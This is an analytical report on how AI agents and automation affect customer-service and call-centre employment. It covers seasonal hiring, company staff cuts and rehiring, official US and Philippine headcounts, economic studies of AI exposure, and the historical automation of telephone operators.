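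The two seasons give a rough upper limit on how far automation could replace staff. The IRS badly needed software to do so and already had voicebots on 28 lines, but automation completed 300,000 more calls in a year when staff answered two million fewer. Newer AI agents might do better, but the IRS did not have them. Its plans for generative AI were on hold while the Treasury drew up its own strategy.

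The peak was much worse in 2021, when taxpayers had questions about pandemic payments and delayed refunds and the IRS received about 195 million calls. Staff answered 11 million and automated systems answered 24 million, though the agency counted automated answers differently then. About 160 million calls ended in a busy signal, a disconnection or the caller giving up. Many of the calls were probably people redialling, as in the Missouri benefits case, so a shortage of capacity at a peak can also increase the number of calls the software has to handle.

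### Shopping festivals and insurance enrolment

In the August 2024 trial, Taobao's AI agent finished 2% of chats, and an average chat took 248 seconds of a worker's time. At those rates, on a festival day with a million chats, the agent would handle 20,000 and save nearly 1,400 hours of work out of about 69,000. In eight-hour shifts, that is the work of about 170 people out of 8,600. An agent that finished 16% of chats, which would mean finishing 80% of those on a fifth of all subjects, would save the work of nearly 1,400 people.

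The trial ran in August, outside the large June and November festivals, so it did not test the software under the heaviest load. Because Taobao pays its workers by the chat, it may not hire fewer people when software takes some of the extra chats at a festival. Existing workers may instead earn less from the busy weeks.

Health-insurance enrolment is a harder peak to automate. At Colorado's exchange, the average call stayed near 14 minutes even in the enrolment months. If the peak consisted mainly of quick, repeated questions, calls should have been shorter in those months. Choosing a plan involves income, family members and doctors, and a wrong answer can leave someone without cover for a year. An assistant that helps staff find the rules may save more time on these calls than an AI agent working alone.

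Software sellers report success at seasonal peaks, but their claims seldom concern hiring. Salesforce, for instance, said in 2024 that its AI agent had raised case resolution by more than 40% compared with an earlier chatbot at Wiley, an academic publisher that is busiest at the start of term. To show an effect on temporary jobs, Wiley would have to publish how many people it hired and how many enquiries it received each term, before and after it adopted the agent.

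### Reading the holiday-hiring figures

American employers hired fewer seasonal workers in 2025. The National Retail Federation, a trade body, expected retailers to hire between 265,000 and 365,000 for the holidays, down from 442,000 in 2024. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks hiring announcements, forecast the smallest seasonal increase in retail jobs since 2009.

These figures are weak evidence about contact centres. Most of the jobs are in shops and warehouses. Temporary representatives often work for outsourcing companies or government contractors, whose jobs are not counted as retail. A retailer could halve its seasonal contact-centre staff without visibly changing the national total.

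Other causes can also explain the decline. Challenger named tariffs and inflation alongside automation. Retailers that expect higher costs or weak sales hire less regardless of what software they own, and some ask their permanent staff to work longer hours instead. The automation itself may be warehouse robots, self-checkout tills or chatbots.

A useful dataset would follow individual contact centres and record the number of temporary representatives, the calls received and the waiting time at each peak. Companies already hold most of these records. Researchers could then compare centres that introduced an AI agent before a given season with similar ones that introduced it afterwards. A large outsourcing firm could also run an experiment by giving the software to a random half of its clients' seasonal teams and letting managers decide how many people to recruit for each.

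### Recruiting and training temporary staff

Automation can also help a centre find temporary staff and get them working sooner. The IRS needs about 16 weeks to train someone fully for phones and letters. In 2026 it borrowed people from other departments for 120 days, which would have left about a month of useful work after training, and it had to extend most of the assignments into October.

New staff gain most from an AI assistant. This matters more in seasonal jobs than in long-term ones, because a worker hired for eight weeks leaves before fully learning the job. Suppose the centre in the worked example needs temporary workers to do the work of 95 experienced staff. If each temporary worker does three-quarters as much as an experienced one, the centre must hire 127. If an assistant raises that to nine-tenths, it must hire 106, which is 21 fewer, without automating any calls.

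An AI agent may undo part of that gain, because it takes the simple calls that centres often give to temporary staff. The company then needs fewer temporary workers, but the ones it still hires handle calls about billing disputes and failed deliveries in their first week.

Software can also interview applicants. For *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel ran a field experiment with a recruitment company filling customer-service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions.

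Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive a job offer and 18% more likely to start work. The share of all applicants who were still in the job after 30 days was 17% higher. That nearly matches the rise in starters, so people hired through AI interviews seem to have stayed at about the usual rate. When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% chose the AI.

For a centre that needs 95 temporary staff, an 18% rise in the share of applicants who start work would cut the number it must interview by about 15%. An AI interviewer can also interview many people at once, including in the evening and at weekends, which should help most when an employer has to fill hundreds of posts within a few weeks. The experiment did not focus on seasonal work, and 30 days is only about half of an eight-week contract. It does show how automation could increase the supply of temporary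 representatives while AI agents reduce the demand for them.

Faster hiring would most help employers that cannot predict their peak. If a centre could recruit and train people in three weeks instead of three months, it could see how many calls its software completed early in the season before deciding how many people to hire. It would need fewer spare staff in case the forecast was wrong. At the IRS in 2026, however, the slowest step was getting the Treasury's permission to hire.

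## What companies have done with their customer-service staff

About one customer-service department in five has cut representatives and cited AI as the reason. The average cut was a sixth of the staff, and many more departments have stopped hiring. A few large companies have gone much further, while Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia each cut staff and then partly changed course. It is easier to find out whether a company attributed its cuts to AI than whether AI did the work of the people who left.

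### Cuts and hiring freezes

Gartner surveyed 275 customer-service leaders in July and August 2026, and 21% said their organisations had reduced the number of representatives because of AI. Gibson reports that these organisations cut an average of 16.7% of their workforce over the previous 18 months. If the others made no such cuts, the average reduction across all 275 was 0.21 × 16.7%, or about 3.5%.

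That average gives a helpdesk of 30 people the same weight as a bank with 3,000, so it does not estimate the share of jobs lost. Suppose 21 in every 100 organisations made the average cut. If those 21 had 1,000 representatives each and the other 79 had 100 each, the total number of representatives would fall by about 12%. If the sizes were reversed, it would fall by 0.4%. Forrester expects the deepest cuts at organisations with the most enquiries, which would put the true share of jobs lost above 3.5%.

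Hiring freezes could raise the average reduction further. In the same survey, 45% of leaders reported a hiring freeze and only 20% used forced reductions. Since 21% said AI had reduced their staff, at least 24% had a freeze but did not report a reduction because of AI. At the 30% annual turnover that Forrester's Max Ball described, a department that hired nobody would lose about 16% of its staff in six months. Many of the freezes were therefore probably recent or partial, or the leaders attributed the lost jobs to something other than AI. If the extra 24% of organisations had also shrunk by 16.7%, the average reduction would be 7.5%.

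Emily Potosky, a Gartner analyst, told Gibson that most of the ways leaders are changing the size of their workforce are indirect and will take time to show results. Some of these methods do not reduce a company's total employment. In the survey, 39% of leaders were moving representatives to other parts of the business and 71% to different roles within customer service. More than half had hired specialists to support their AI projects.

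A count of representatives also leaves out their managers. Forrester says contact centres already employ fewer team leaders and that AI is replacing jobs in coaching and scheduling.

### Why surveys give different answers

Gartner surveyed 321 service leaders in September and October 2025. Gartner (2025) emphasised that only 20% had cut staff because of AI. The following April, Gartner (2026) reported from the same survey that 31% had made AI-driven layoffs or were planning them, and that 63% were shrinking their front-line staff through attrition.

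| Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 321 service leaders, autumn 2025 | Had reduced representatives because of AI | 20% |
| The same leaders | Had made or planned layoffs because of AI, up to March 2027 | 31% |
| The same leaders | Were reducing front-line staff through attrition | 63% |
| The same leaders | Had stable staffing and more customers to serve | 55% |
| 275 service leaders, summer 2026 | Had reduced representatives because of AI | 21% |
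| The same leaders | Had a hiring freeze | 45% |

The 31% includes plans, while the 20% covers only what had already happened. The answers on attrition and stable staffing add up to 118%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 18% of the leaders said both that they were shrinking their staff and that staffing was stable. They may have described their plans in one answer and their current staffing in the other. Some may also consider staffing stable when a department loses two people out of 100.

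The share of leaders reporting cuts because of AI barely changed between the two surveys. Even if both samples were random, each figure would have a margin of error of four or five percentage points, so the surveys could have missed a modest rise, though probably not a doubling.

Survey results depend on who answers as well as on what is asked. A head of customer service knows the department well but has a reason to defend its size, and may not know what the finance director plans to do next year. In the 2025 survey, 80% of the leaders said they were under pressure to change their workforce. Respondents to general employer surveys are less close to the department. National Technology News' *50% of firms will rehire staff laid off due to AI* cites research by the CIPD, the British professional body for human resources, in which about one employer in six, and a quarter of large private companies,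 expected AI to shrink their workforce in 2026. Those expectations cover whole workforces, so the similarity between one in six and Gartner's 21% is a coincidence.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted roughly 55,000 announced job cuts related to AI in 2025, according to CXM's *Microsoft AI Boss Dials Back Prediction*. The figure covers all kinds of work, not just customer service, and excludes posts that companies leave vacant.

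### Hiring people back

In Gartner's 2026 survey, 7% of leaders said they had already rehired people after earlier reductions, and 11% planned to do so within 18 months. If all the organisations that rehired had cut staff because of AI, they would make up a third of those that made such cuts. The share could be lower, because some of the earlier reductions may have had other causes.

Kathy Ross, another Gartner analyst, blames managers who cut staff based on what they expect AI to do. If the software then handles fewer or simpler contacts than they planned for, the remaining staff cannot keep up. The company has to recruit and train replacements, which takes months, and it has lost the knowledge of the people who left.

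In February 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that half of the companies that attributed staff cuts to AI would rehire by 2027, for similar work under different job titles. A company that dismissed 500 people and hired ten would count towards that half. In October, Gartner (2026) forecast that by 2029 employers would rehire 30% of the employees they had replaced with AI, across all kinds of work and often at a higher cost, unless they planned their workforces better. Most of the replaced employees would therefore not be rehired by then.

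Klarna, a buy-now-pay-later company, is the best-known example of a company changing course on automating customer service. In 2024 it said its AI agent could do the work of 700 representatives. Customer Experience Dive reports that Klarna paused hiring and laid off customer-service staff, then began hiring representatives again in 2025.

Klarna's figure of 700 describes an amount of work, and its meaning depends on how the company calculated it. If Klarna counted chats instead of hours, and the software took the short ones, the figure would overstate the staff time saved. A company that stopped hiring because of such a figure would soon be short of staff. Klarna may have started hiring again because it had made that mistake, or because it found that customers wanted to talk to a person. Hiring again does not mean that it switched off the AI agent, since a company can need more staff than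 it kept but fewer than it once had.

### Commonwealth Bank, at home and abroad

In 2024 Matt Comyn, chief executive of the Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, was cautious about AI in customer service. According to the Australian Computer Society (ACS), he told shareholders that chatbots might be most useful during surges in enquiries, such as after a mass fraud. He also said it would take time before the bank was confident it could control the risks.

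Nine months later, in July 2025, the bank announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs. It said a new AI bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to IT Pro. The Finance Sector Union said this was the first time the bank had told it of job cuts because of AI. The union counted 90 lost roles in total, including the 45 (O'Neill, 2025, *CBA to axe call centre jobs in AI-fuelled reductions*).

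The bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week would hardly have justified cutting 45 jobs. At six minutes each, those calls are 200 hours of work. If each representative is paid for 38 hours a week, spends half of them on the phones, and is busy for 88% of that time, as in the worked example of a centre with 68 people on duty, that is the work of about 12 people. Each call would have to last about 23 minutes to keep 45 people busy, and the calls that software takes are usually the short ones. The 45 may have had other duties as well.

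The bank withdrew the 45 redundancies within weeks. Brunskill, writing for the Australian news site Capital Brief, cites an ABC News report that the bot had increased the number of calls.

By July 2026, the bank had made far larger cuts outside Australia. Bloomberg reported that hundreds of people who answered the bank's online chats had lost their roles as AI took over more of the conversations. ACS identifies their employer as Nutun, an outsourcing company in Johannesburg. One person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the bank was saving tens of millions of dollars a year. Meanwhile, the bank said it had added more than 140 roles at its Australian call centres in six months. Counting only Australian jobs would therefore miss the overall fall in the bank's customer-service workforce once contractors are included.

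Rachel Round, who manages the bank's self-service channels, said that customers resolved about 85% of self-service messaging conversations within that channel in May 2026. Like other containment figures, this doesn't show how many customers came back or phoned instead, but it suggests that the software, apparently unlike the 2025 bot, was doing much of the work that Nutun's staff used to do.

The two episodes also differ in who could object. The 45 Australians had a union that publicly challenged the bank, and the bank reversed the decision. The contractors in Johannesburg worked for another company, and the bank could reduce their work by buying less from that company.

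### Salesforce, Microsoft, Uber and Hyatt

Salesforce cut its support staff by 44%, from about 9,000 to about 5,000, which is among the deepest cuts that any company has credited to AI. The average cut in Gartner's survey was 16.7%. Rogelberg reports that Salesforce's remaining support staff share the work with AI agents.

Salesforce's own figures make a link with AI plausible, since the software had taken roughly half of the enquiries. If the total number of enquiries had not changed, 56% of the former staff would now be handling 50% of the former number. Each person would have about 10% fewer, as one would expect if the software took the easier half. The figures do not show how many of the 4,000 people were dismissed, moved to other jobs, or left without being replaced, or whether the department was overstaffed to begin with.

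Microsoft has also cut its customer-service workforce from about 50,000 to 40,000 "in recent years", according to Slashdot's *'AI's Decimation of Call Center Jobs Has Begun'*, which quotes Bloomberg's July 2026 report at length. The figures include contractors and come from an unnamed person familiar with the operations. Judson Althoff, who runs Microsoft's sales and service operations, has said that AI saves about $750 million a year in customer-service costs. In 2025 he put the previous year's saving in call centres at about $500 million, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft saved $500 million using AI*.

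The $750 million is more than the loss of 10,000 roles would normally save. At Rogelberg's average pay for an American call-centre worker, $2,866 a month, 10,000 people would earn about $344 million a year. If salaries are at least 60% of the cost of running a centre, the full cost is at most $573 million, and much less for staff in the Philippines. Microsoft's technical staff may be paid more than average, but more likely the company also counts time saved by the remaining staff and the cost of people it would otherwise have hired. These savings may be real, but they depend on an estimate of what would have happened without the software.

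Uber cut 10% of its customer-service jobs in July 2026. The company said it wanted to "simplify operations, strengthen in-person collaboration, and continue to embrace AI", according to UC Today's *AI Is No Longer Just Assisting Agents* (2026). It also reportedly asked remote workers in the team to move to one of its main offices (Cole, *Uber Cuts 10% of Customer Service Team as AI Reshapes CX Operations*, 2026). Megha Yethadka, who runs the operation, wrote to staff, "We cannot scale frontier technology on top of fragmented processes." By her account, Uber was reorganising so that it could use more AI later, so some of the lost jobs may have included work that AI was not yet doing.

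Hyatt, the hotel company, cut 30% of its in-house support staff for the Americas in 2025, and a spokesperson said the decision was unrelated to AI. Yet Hyatt is using AI to change reservations and send receipts, and the head of its AI work told Bloomberg that reducing support costs was "clearly a driver". Both statements could be true if Hyatt cut the staff first and introduced the software afterwards to avoid hiring them back. UC Today argues that whether AI caused the cuts makes little difference to the staff, since the software takes over the same simple work. But it matters for predicting what AI will do elsewhere, because if Hyatt would have made the cuts anyway, they are not evidence that AI can replace 30% of support staff.

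### AI as cause and as explanation

Many companies were paying for AI projects by reducing their workforces, according to Gartner research reported in *Workforce cuts risk undermining AI investments* (Woollacott, December 2026). These companies saved on salaries before AI had replaced anyone, and hoped that the software would fill the gap.

Gartner's survey of service leaders suggests that companies commonly cut staff because of AI before getting the return they expected from it. In *AI ROI falls short for customer service*, Gibson (2026) reports that only 4% of the organisations had got that return. Since 21% had cut staff because of AI, at least four-fifths of those that cut had not got the return they expected. Some of the cuts may still have been justified, because a return can be lower than expected and still be profitable.

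Companies also had other reasons to cut customer-service staff in these years. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, just as generative AI became widely available, and higher borrowing costs give companies a reason to cut departments that don't bring in sales. According to Apollo's analysis, some companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic. Such a company could install an AI agent, return to its old size and attribute a large saving to AI.

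In February 2026, Ross said that broader economic conditions, "rather than automation alone", had influenced most recent workforce reductions. Her statement allows for AI as one of several causes. iTnews Asia's *Half of firms that cut customer service staff due to AI* restated this as the stronger claim that most of the layoffs announced in 2025 were unrelated to AI. Gartner did not explain in its release how it separated the causes, and nobody can separate them using only a company's announcement.

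Offshoring can make AI seem responsible for more job cuts than it was, because a company that reports the cuts may not report its contract for overseas workers. If a company cuts 500 representatives in Texas, buys an AI agent and signs a contract for 400 people in Manila, the software may have replaced only 100.

Companies also have reasons to exaggerate AI's part. Job cuts sound better to investors when they result from new technology than from weak sales or poor planning, and Bloomberg notes that executives are under pressure to show they are embracing AI. Salesforce's and Microsoft's own departments also serve as advertisements for the software the companies sell. Salespeople at several technology companies told Bloomberg that they routinely present such software as a way to lower labour costs, although the industry often says in public that the software exists to help workers.

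Companies have an incentive not to blame AI for job cuts when they face their staff, a union or their customers. Commonwealth Bank named AI as the reason for its 45 job cuts, which led to a public dispute and a reversal of the cuts. An employer that saw this might prefer to leave posts empty and say nothing. A list of announced AI layoffs can therefore include cuts that AI did not cause and leave out jobs that it did remove.

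Outsourcing companies have less to gain by exaggerating AI's effects. Several have warned investors that their clients' use of AI could reduce their revenue and profit margins, according to Outlook Business. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning is not evidence that the loss has happened. When it does happen, few of the usual counts of jobs lost to AI will include the resulting cuts. A bank that buys fewer hours from a contractor has dismissed nobody, and the contractor can attribute the jobs it then cuts to a smaller contract.

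## What employment figures show

Headcounts include job losses from unfilled vacancies and shrinking contracts, which lists of announced layoffs leave out. By the main official count, the United States lost about a tenth of its customer service representatives between May 2022 and May 2025. Philippine contact centres kept growing over those years, while the broadest estimate of worldwide headcount has been falling since the end of 2023. Economists disagree about how much AI contributed to these changes, and much of their evidence predates the AI agents now in use.

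### A shrinking world total and a growing Philippines

Revelio Labs, a workforce-data company, reports that call-centre employment is falling worldwide, while figures from Torsten Slok of Apollo show it rising in the Philippines. Revelio Labs has 70 quarterly readings of worldwide headcount since 2009. Only the latest eight were lower than a year earlier, and the most recent fall was the steepest. Seventy quarters from the start of 2009 run to June 2026, so the 5.3% loss since December 2023 took about two and a half years, or roughly 2% a year. Slok's series, as Rogelberg reported in May 2026, shows Philippine call-centre employment rising every year from 2016 to 2025 and reaching two million.

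Slok's figure of two million is too high for Philippine call centres. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist J.C. Punongbayan puts the country's whole outsourcing industry, which includes IT services, at about 1.9 million workers in 2025. The contact-centre segment had 1.68 million, including some back-office workers. But the segment added roughly 60,000 jobs that year, so Slok is right that employment is growing.

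Call-centre employment can grow in the Philippines while the world total falls. If there were ten million call-centre workers worldwide, a 2% fall would remove 200,000 jobs in a year. If the Philippines added 60,000 jobs in that year, all other countries together would lose 260,000. Some offshore sites are also losing jobs. Sharma (2026), in *QA*, reports that Jamaica's outsourcing association called back its founding president in July 2026 to help the country recover 10,000 jobs.

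The two sources also count people differently. Revelio Labs builds its estimates largely from online professional profiles, which many call-centre workers do not have or do not update. The Philippine figures come from the industry's own association, which has an interest in reporting growth.

Revelio Labs finds that call-centre headcount in middle-income countries has stalled or declined since ChatGPT appeared, while other office work has kept growing. This conflicts with the reported growth in the Philippines, a middle-income country with one of the largest call-centre workforces in the world. Either losses in other middle-income countries offset that growth, or one of the two counts is wrong.

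The evidence for India is weaker. Slok (2026), in *Where Is the AI Jobs Shock*, relies on the national unemployment rate, which is a poor measure of call-centre employment. CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026) reports that automation has started to replace tasks in both countries, but neither source gives a headcount.

### Slower growth in the Philippines

Employment in the Philippine industry rose 8.2% in 2023, according to Nearshore Americas' *The Philippine Paradox*, and 3.7% in 2025, according to The Straits Times. Sellers reports that the association expects 1.96 million jobs at the end of 2026, a rise of about 3%. In July 2026 the association replaced its 2028 target of 2.5 million jobs with a range of 1.85 million to 2.14 million. The low end of that range is below the industry's 2025 employment.

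The new range is weak evidence that AI is destroying jobs, because the industry would probably have missed the old target anyway. Punongbayan calculates that it would have had to grow 9.6% a year from 2025 to meet that target. The association's president, Jack Madrid, blamed AI, but also changes in what clients buy and stronger foreign competition.

The revenue forecasts are a better guide to how the work is changing. The association expects revenue to rise from about $40 billion in 2025 to between $43.3 billion and $50.5 billion in 2028. If the low revenue forecast is paired with the low jobs forecast, and the high with the high, revenue per worker rises 11% to 12%, from about $21,000 to between $23,400 and $23,600. At 2025's revenue per worker, the industry would need about 2.06 million people to earn $43.3 billion, roughly 200,000 more than the low jobs forecast. AI can account for only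 part of that gap, since inflation raises prices and the industry is trying to sell more specialised services.

Nearshore Americas reports that clients increasingly pay outsourcing companies for results instead of hours. This gives the companies a stronger reason to employ fewer people, because they keep the savings when software shortens the work, whereas under hourly billing they would lose revenue.

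The headcount may also lag behind job losses. Philippine law lets employers put workers on "floating status", which suspends them for up to six months without ending their employment. Former staff of TTEC, an American outsourcing company, allege that they lost their jobs after the telecoms company Verizon ended its contract, and TTEC has allegedly suspended at least 1,500 people. If the association counts suspended workers as employed, its total will fall months after the work has gone.

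### The American counts

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes several counts of customer-service representatives, which differ on how fast the occupation is shrinking and when the fall began. One count, from a survey of employers about the jobs their staff do, was 2.92 million in 2019, 2.88 million in 2022, 2.86 million in 2023 and 2.73 million in 2024. It fell by a further 130,180 in the year to May 2025, the Daily Herald reported. The survey pools three years of responses, so it smooths out sudden changes and picks them up late.

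In the bureau's household survey, which asks people about their own jobs, the number of full-time representatives fell 10%, from 2.16 million in 2023 to 1.94 million in 2024, according to FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The number barely changed in 2025, but it had been lower in 2021, at 1.86 million. The survey includes few people in any one occupation, so a single year's change could be partly chance.

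| Official measure | Whom it covers | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupational survey | Representatives employed in all industries | 2,725,930 (May 2024) | 2,595,750 (May 2025) | −4.8% |
| Household survey | Full-time representatives | 1,936,000 (2024) | 1,928,000 (2025) | −0.4% |
| Starting figure for ten-year projections | Representatives, including the self-employed | 2,814,000 (2024) | 2,666,000 (2025) | −5.3% |
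| Monthly payroll survey | Non-supervisory staff of telephone call centres | 280,800 (October 2025) | 263,200 (September 2026) | −6.3% |

Only the payroll survey has figures for 2026 so far. Its call-centre category covers firms that handle calls for other companies. A bank's own call centre counts as banking, so the category includes only about a tenth as many workers as the customer-service occupation.

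Over the same eleven months, non-supervisory employment rose 1.2% across professional and business services, the wider sector that includes call centres, and 2% at temporary-help agencies, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A general slump therefore does not explain the fall in that category. Some agency staff answer phones for clients, so a few of the missing jobs may have moved to agencies.

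Call centres still hire for the busy season. They employed 258,900 non-supervisory staff in July 2026 and 269,600 in October, a 4% rise ahead of the winter peak, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures that are not seasonally adjusted. Comparing this rise with those of earlier autumns could show whether seasonal hiring has weakened, though the figures exclude many temporary representatives because they work for retailers or agencies.

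Forrester reports that growth in customer service salaries has stagnated since May 2025. If the occupation were shrinking because employers could not find enough representatives, wages should be rising quickly. The stagnation fits a fall in labour demand better than a shortage of applicants.

### The official projection and the claim of 218,000 lost jobs

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives*, updated in August 2026, projects that the occupation will lose 141,800 jobs between 2025 and 2035, about 5% of its total. The bureau's *Occupations with the largest job declines* projects larger losses only for cashiers and general office clerks. The bureau expects total employment to grow 3.5% over the same period. It still expects 289,500 openings for representatives a year, all to replace people who change occupation or leave the labour force.

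The bureau expects automated systems to take over more tasks gradually, especially in retail. But in the occupational survey, employment fell almost as much in the year to May 2025 as the bureau expects it to fall in ten years. If the occupation kept shrinking by 4.8% a year, it would be 39% smaller after a decade. Forrester's forecast for existing jobs implies much faster losses, of about 15% a year until 2030.

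Some in the industry cite a larger loss. According to CMP Research, which studies the contact-centre industry, more than 218,000 front-line roles disappeared between 2024 and 2025, leaving 2,595,750, fewer than the bureau had projected for 2034. Lewis reports the finding in *The Contact Center Workforce Just Hit Its 2034 Forecast, Nine Years Early*, an article on a voice-AI seller's website.

CMP's figure of 218,000 lost jobs seems to come from mixing two official series. The 2,595,750 matches the occupational survey's count for May 2025. WageDex, a careers website, lists 2,814,000 jobs for 2024, which is the starting figure for the bureau's earlier projection. The difference is 218,250. The projection series is larger partly because it includes self-employed people, so some of the apparent loss is only a difference in coverage. Measured within a single series, the loss is 130,180 or 148,000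 jobs, depending on the series, so CMP's figure is roughly a half to two-thirds too high.

The claim about 2034 is better supported. WageDex gives the earlier projection for that year as 2,660,300 jobs, and the bureau's new starting figure for 2025 is only 5,700 higher. By these figures, almost all of the loss expected over the decade came in the first year. However, the bureau recalculates the starting figure for each new projection, so revisions may account for some of the fall.

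### Offshoring and the timing of the decline

The occupational survey gives little evidence that the number of customer-service representatives was falling steadily before generative AI. The number peaked in 2019, fell during the pandemic and recovered to within 1.4% of the peak by 2022. It fell steeply later, by 4.6% in the year to May 2024 and 4.8% in the year after.

AI agents can explain little of the first year's loss, because companies began using them widely only in 2024. The survey also records changes late, so the real decline may have started before May 2023. Higher interest rates, the end of pandemic hiring and ordinary self-service apps are more likely causes for that period. AI agents could explain more of the second year's loss, although the rate of decline hardly changed when companies adopted them.

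Offshoring also explains some of the decline, but the Philippines added too few jobs to explain all of it. Even if all 60,000 contact-centre jobs that the Philippines added in 2025 had come from the United States, they would equal less than half of the 130,180 American jobs lost in the year to May 2025. Some of the new Philippine jobs also serve customers in other countries. Work may have moved to other offshore sites, but moving work cannot by itself reduce the worldwide total by 5.3%, so some work must also have disappeared or been done by fewer people.

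Revelio Labs' comparison with other office jobs is the best clue in these headcounts that AI played a part. Call-centre employment in middle-income countries moved in line with other administrative jobs until ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, then fell behind. A general slowdown in office hiring would have affected both groups. But call centres also compete with company apps and websites, which were improving in the same years and did not depend on ChatGPT.

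Punongbayan points out that clients may postpone expansion in the Philippines because of the Keep Call Centers in America bill and the Federal Communications Commission's proposals to bring work back to the United States, even before any new rule takes effect. If Philippine hiring falls over the next few years, headcounts alone will not show whether AI or the American proposals caused it.

### Three attempts to isolate AI

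Researchers have tried to isolate AI's effect by comparing workers with different exposure to AI, meaning the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or already does. Employment does not always fall in highly exposed jobs. Gizmodo's *American Jobs With AI Exposure Really Are Starting to Disappear, Data Show* reports that employment in 18 occupations that the Bureau of Labor Statistics relates to AI fell 0.2% in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose 0.8%. Employment of customer service representatives, one of the 18, fell 4.8%, so either AI affects them far more than the others or something else is also reducing their numbers.

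In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied monthly records for millions of American workers from the payroll company ADP. They compared age groups in occupations more and less exposed to AI. Because the records included each worker's employer, the economists could also compare people within the same firm, which removes the effect of a bad year that hits all of a company's staff equally.

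The 2025 paper "Canaries in the Coal Mine?" found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to the least exposed since late 2022. Its two main examples were customer service and software development. The number of young customer-service representatives fell, while employment of older ones held steady or grew. Experienced staff know things that are hard to learn from written procedures, which may be why AI replaces them less easily.

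Comparing occupations within the same firm does not distinguish automation of customer service from offshoring. If a company sends its support calls to Manila and keeps its accountants at home, its domestic support staff shrinks relative to its accounting staff, just as it would if software had taken the calls. Rising interest rates could produce the same misleading pattern if they led firms to cut some departments more than others.

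In August 2026, Stanford researchers reported that employment of young workers in jobs exposed to AI was still falling relative to that of young workers in less exposed jobs, according to The Straits Times. Their payroll data, which ran to June, showed that this was mainly because employers were hiring fewer young workers in the exposed jobs. The researchers call the results early and descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect on employment.

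*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found that AI chatbots had no significant effect on pay or hours in any of 11 exposed occupations in Denmark, including customer support. The study surveyed about 25,000 workers and linked their answers to government records of pay and hours. It compared chatbot users with non-users, and workplaces that encouraged the tools with those that did not, before and after ChatGPT appeared. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues summarise the Danish effects as smaller than 1%.

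The Danish study is good evidence that ordinary staff use of chatbots in 2023 and 2024 did not quickly lead to job losses or higher pay. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of AI agents that answer customers without staff. A support worker whose employer bought such an agent might never have used a chatbot, and would then count as a non-user. Pay records of existing workers also leave out people whom companies decided not to hire. Danish employers might also respond differently from American ones, though the age of the software seems a more serious limitation.

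Anthropic published a new measure of jobs' exposure to AI in March 2026. According to Nicastro's *Anthropic Finds Customer Service Reps Among Jobs Most Vulnerable to AI*, it combines what language models could do in theory with the work tasks people already use Claude to automate. Customer service representatives scored 70.1%, second only to computer programmers at 74.5%. An occupation can score highly when a small number of companies automate many of its tasks, so the score does not mean that AI handles 70% of customer contacts.

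Anthropic's researchers then looked for effects on jobs in an official household survey and found no clear rise in unemployment among people in highly exposed occupations. Young workers were about 14% less likely to find a job in those occupations than in 2022, which the company treats as suggestive evidence. That figure covers exposed occupations as a group, so it is not an estimate for customer service. Other causes could also explain the drop, since hiring was unusually strong in 2022. Anthropic sells the technology it was studying, but finding no clear rise in unemployment does not obviously help its sales.

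Unemployment is a weak measure of damage to customer-service jobs, because slower hiring need not raise it. A student who would once have started at a call centre may take a restaurant job or stay in education, and neither counts as unemployment. Slower hiring in one occupation can also easily be too small to show up in national totals, which may be why a June 2026 assessment from Yale's Budget Lab, cited by The Straits Times, found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in American employment or unemployment.

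The three studies contradict each other less than their headlines suggest. American payroll data show fewer young people in jobs exposed to AI, while the Danish study found that people already at work had kept their pay and hours. These findings could both be true if companies first respond to AI by hiring less. To test this for customer service, a researcher would need to know when each employer introduced an AI agent and track that employer's hiring, both at home and through contractors abroad.

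### Where call-centre workers go

People who leave a call centre seldom move up into the office jobs that are still growing. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, 10.8% of those who changed jobs went into technical support, customer success (helping business clients get value from a product), software or data. Median pay in those jobs was 7% to 13% higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. About two-fifths took some other kind of work.

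These figures cover everyone who left, in an occupation where turnover has always been high. Many chose to leave, and someone who resigns for a better offer should do better than someone laid off because their employer lost a contract. People displaced by AI may therefore do worse than the group as a whole. Revelio Labs' figures also do not show whether moving up was any easier before 2023.

Call centres have given many young people and women in poorer countries their first formal office job, so losing these jobs would affect more than the current staff. The Manila Times (2026) reports that the IMF found Philippine call centres have the highest share of jobs at risk of displacement, and that the most exposed workers are women in well-paid service roles. The IMF also found that firms adopting automation have tended to hire people, though firms that are already growing may be the most likely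 to buy new technology. Punongbayan wants employers to offer paid apprenticeships if software takes over the simple work that recruits learn on.

### The telephone operators

American telephone companies automated a similar job a century ago. Operators, most of them young women, connected calls by hand until mechanical switches let callers dial for themselves. AT&T, which ran most of the country's network, converted more than half of it between 1920 and 1940. Because it converted city by city, the economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross could use census records to compare places that had already changed with places that had not in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024).

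Automatic telephone switches eliminated most operator jobs in the cities that adopted them. Young women who reached working age afterwards were still as likely to have a job as those before them. More of them became secretaries, and others took lower-paid service work, for example in restaurants. Feigenbaum and Gross also followed individual women from one census to the next. Women who were already operators when the switches arrived fared worst. Ten years later, they were more likely than similar women elsewhere to be in a lower-paid occupation or to have stopped working.

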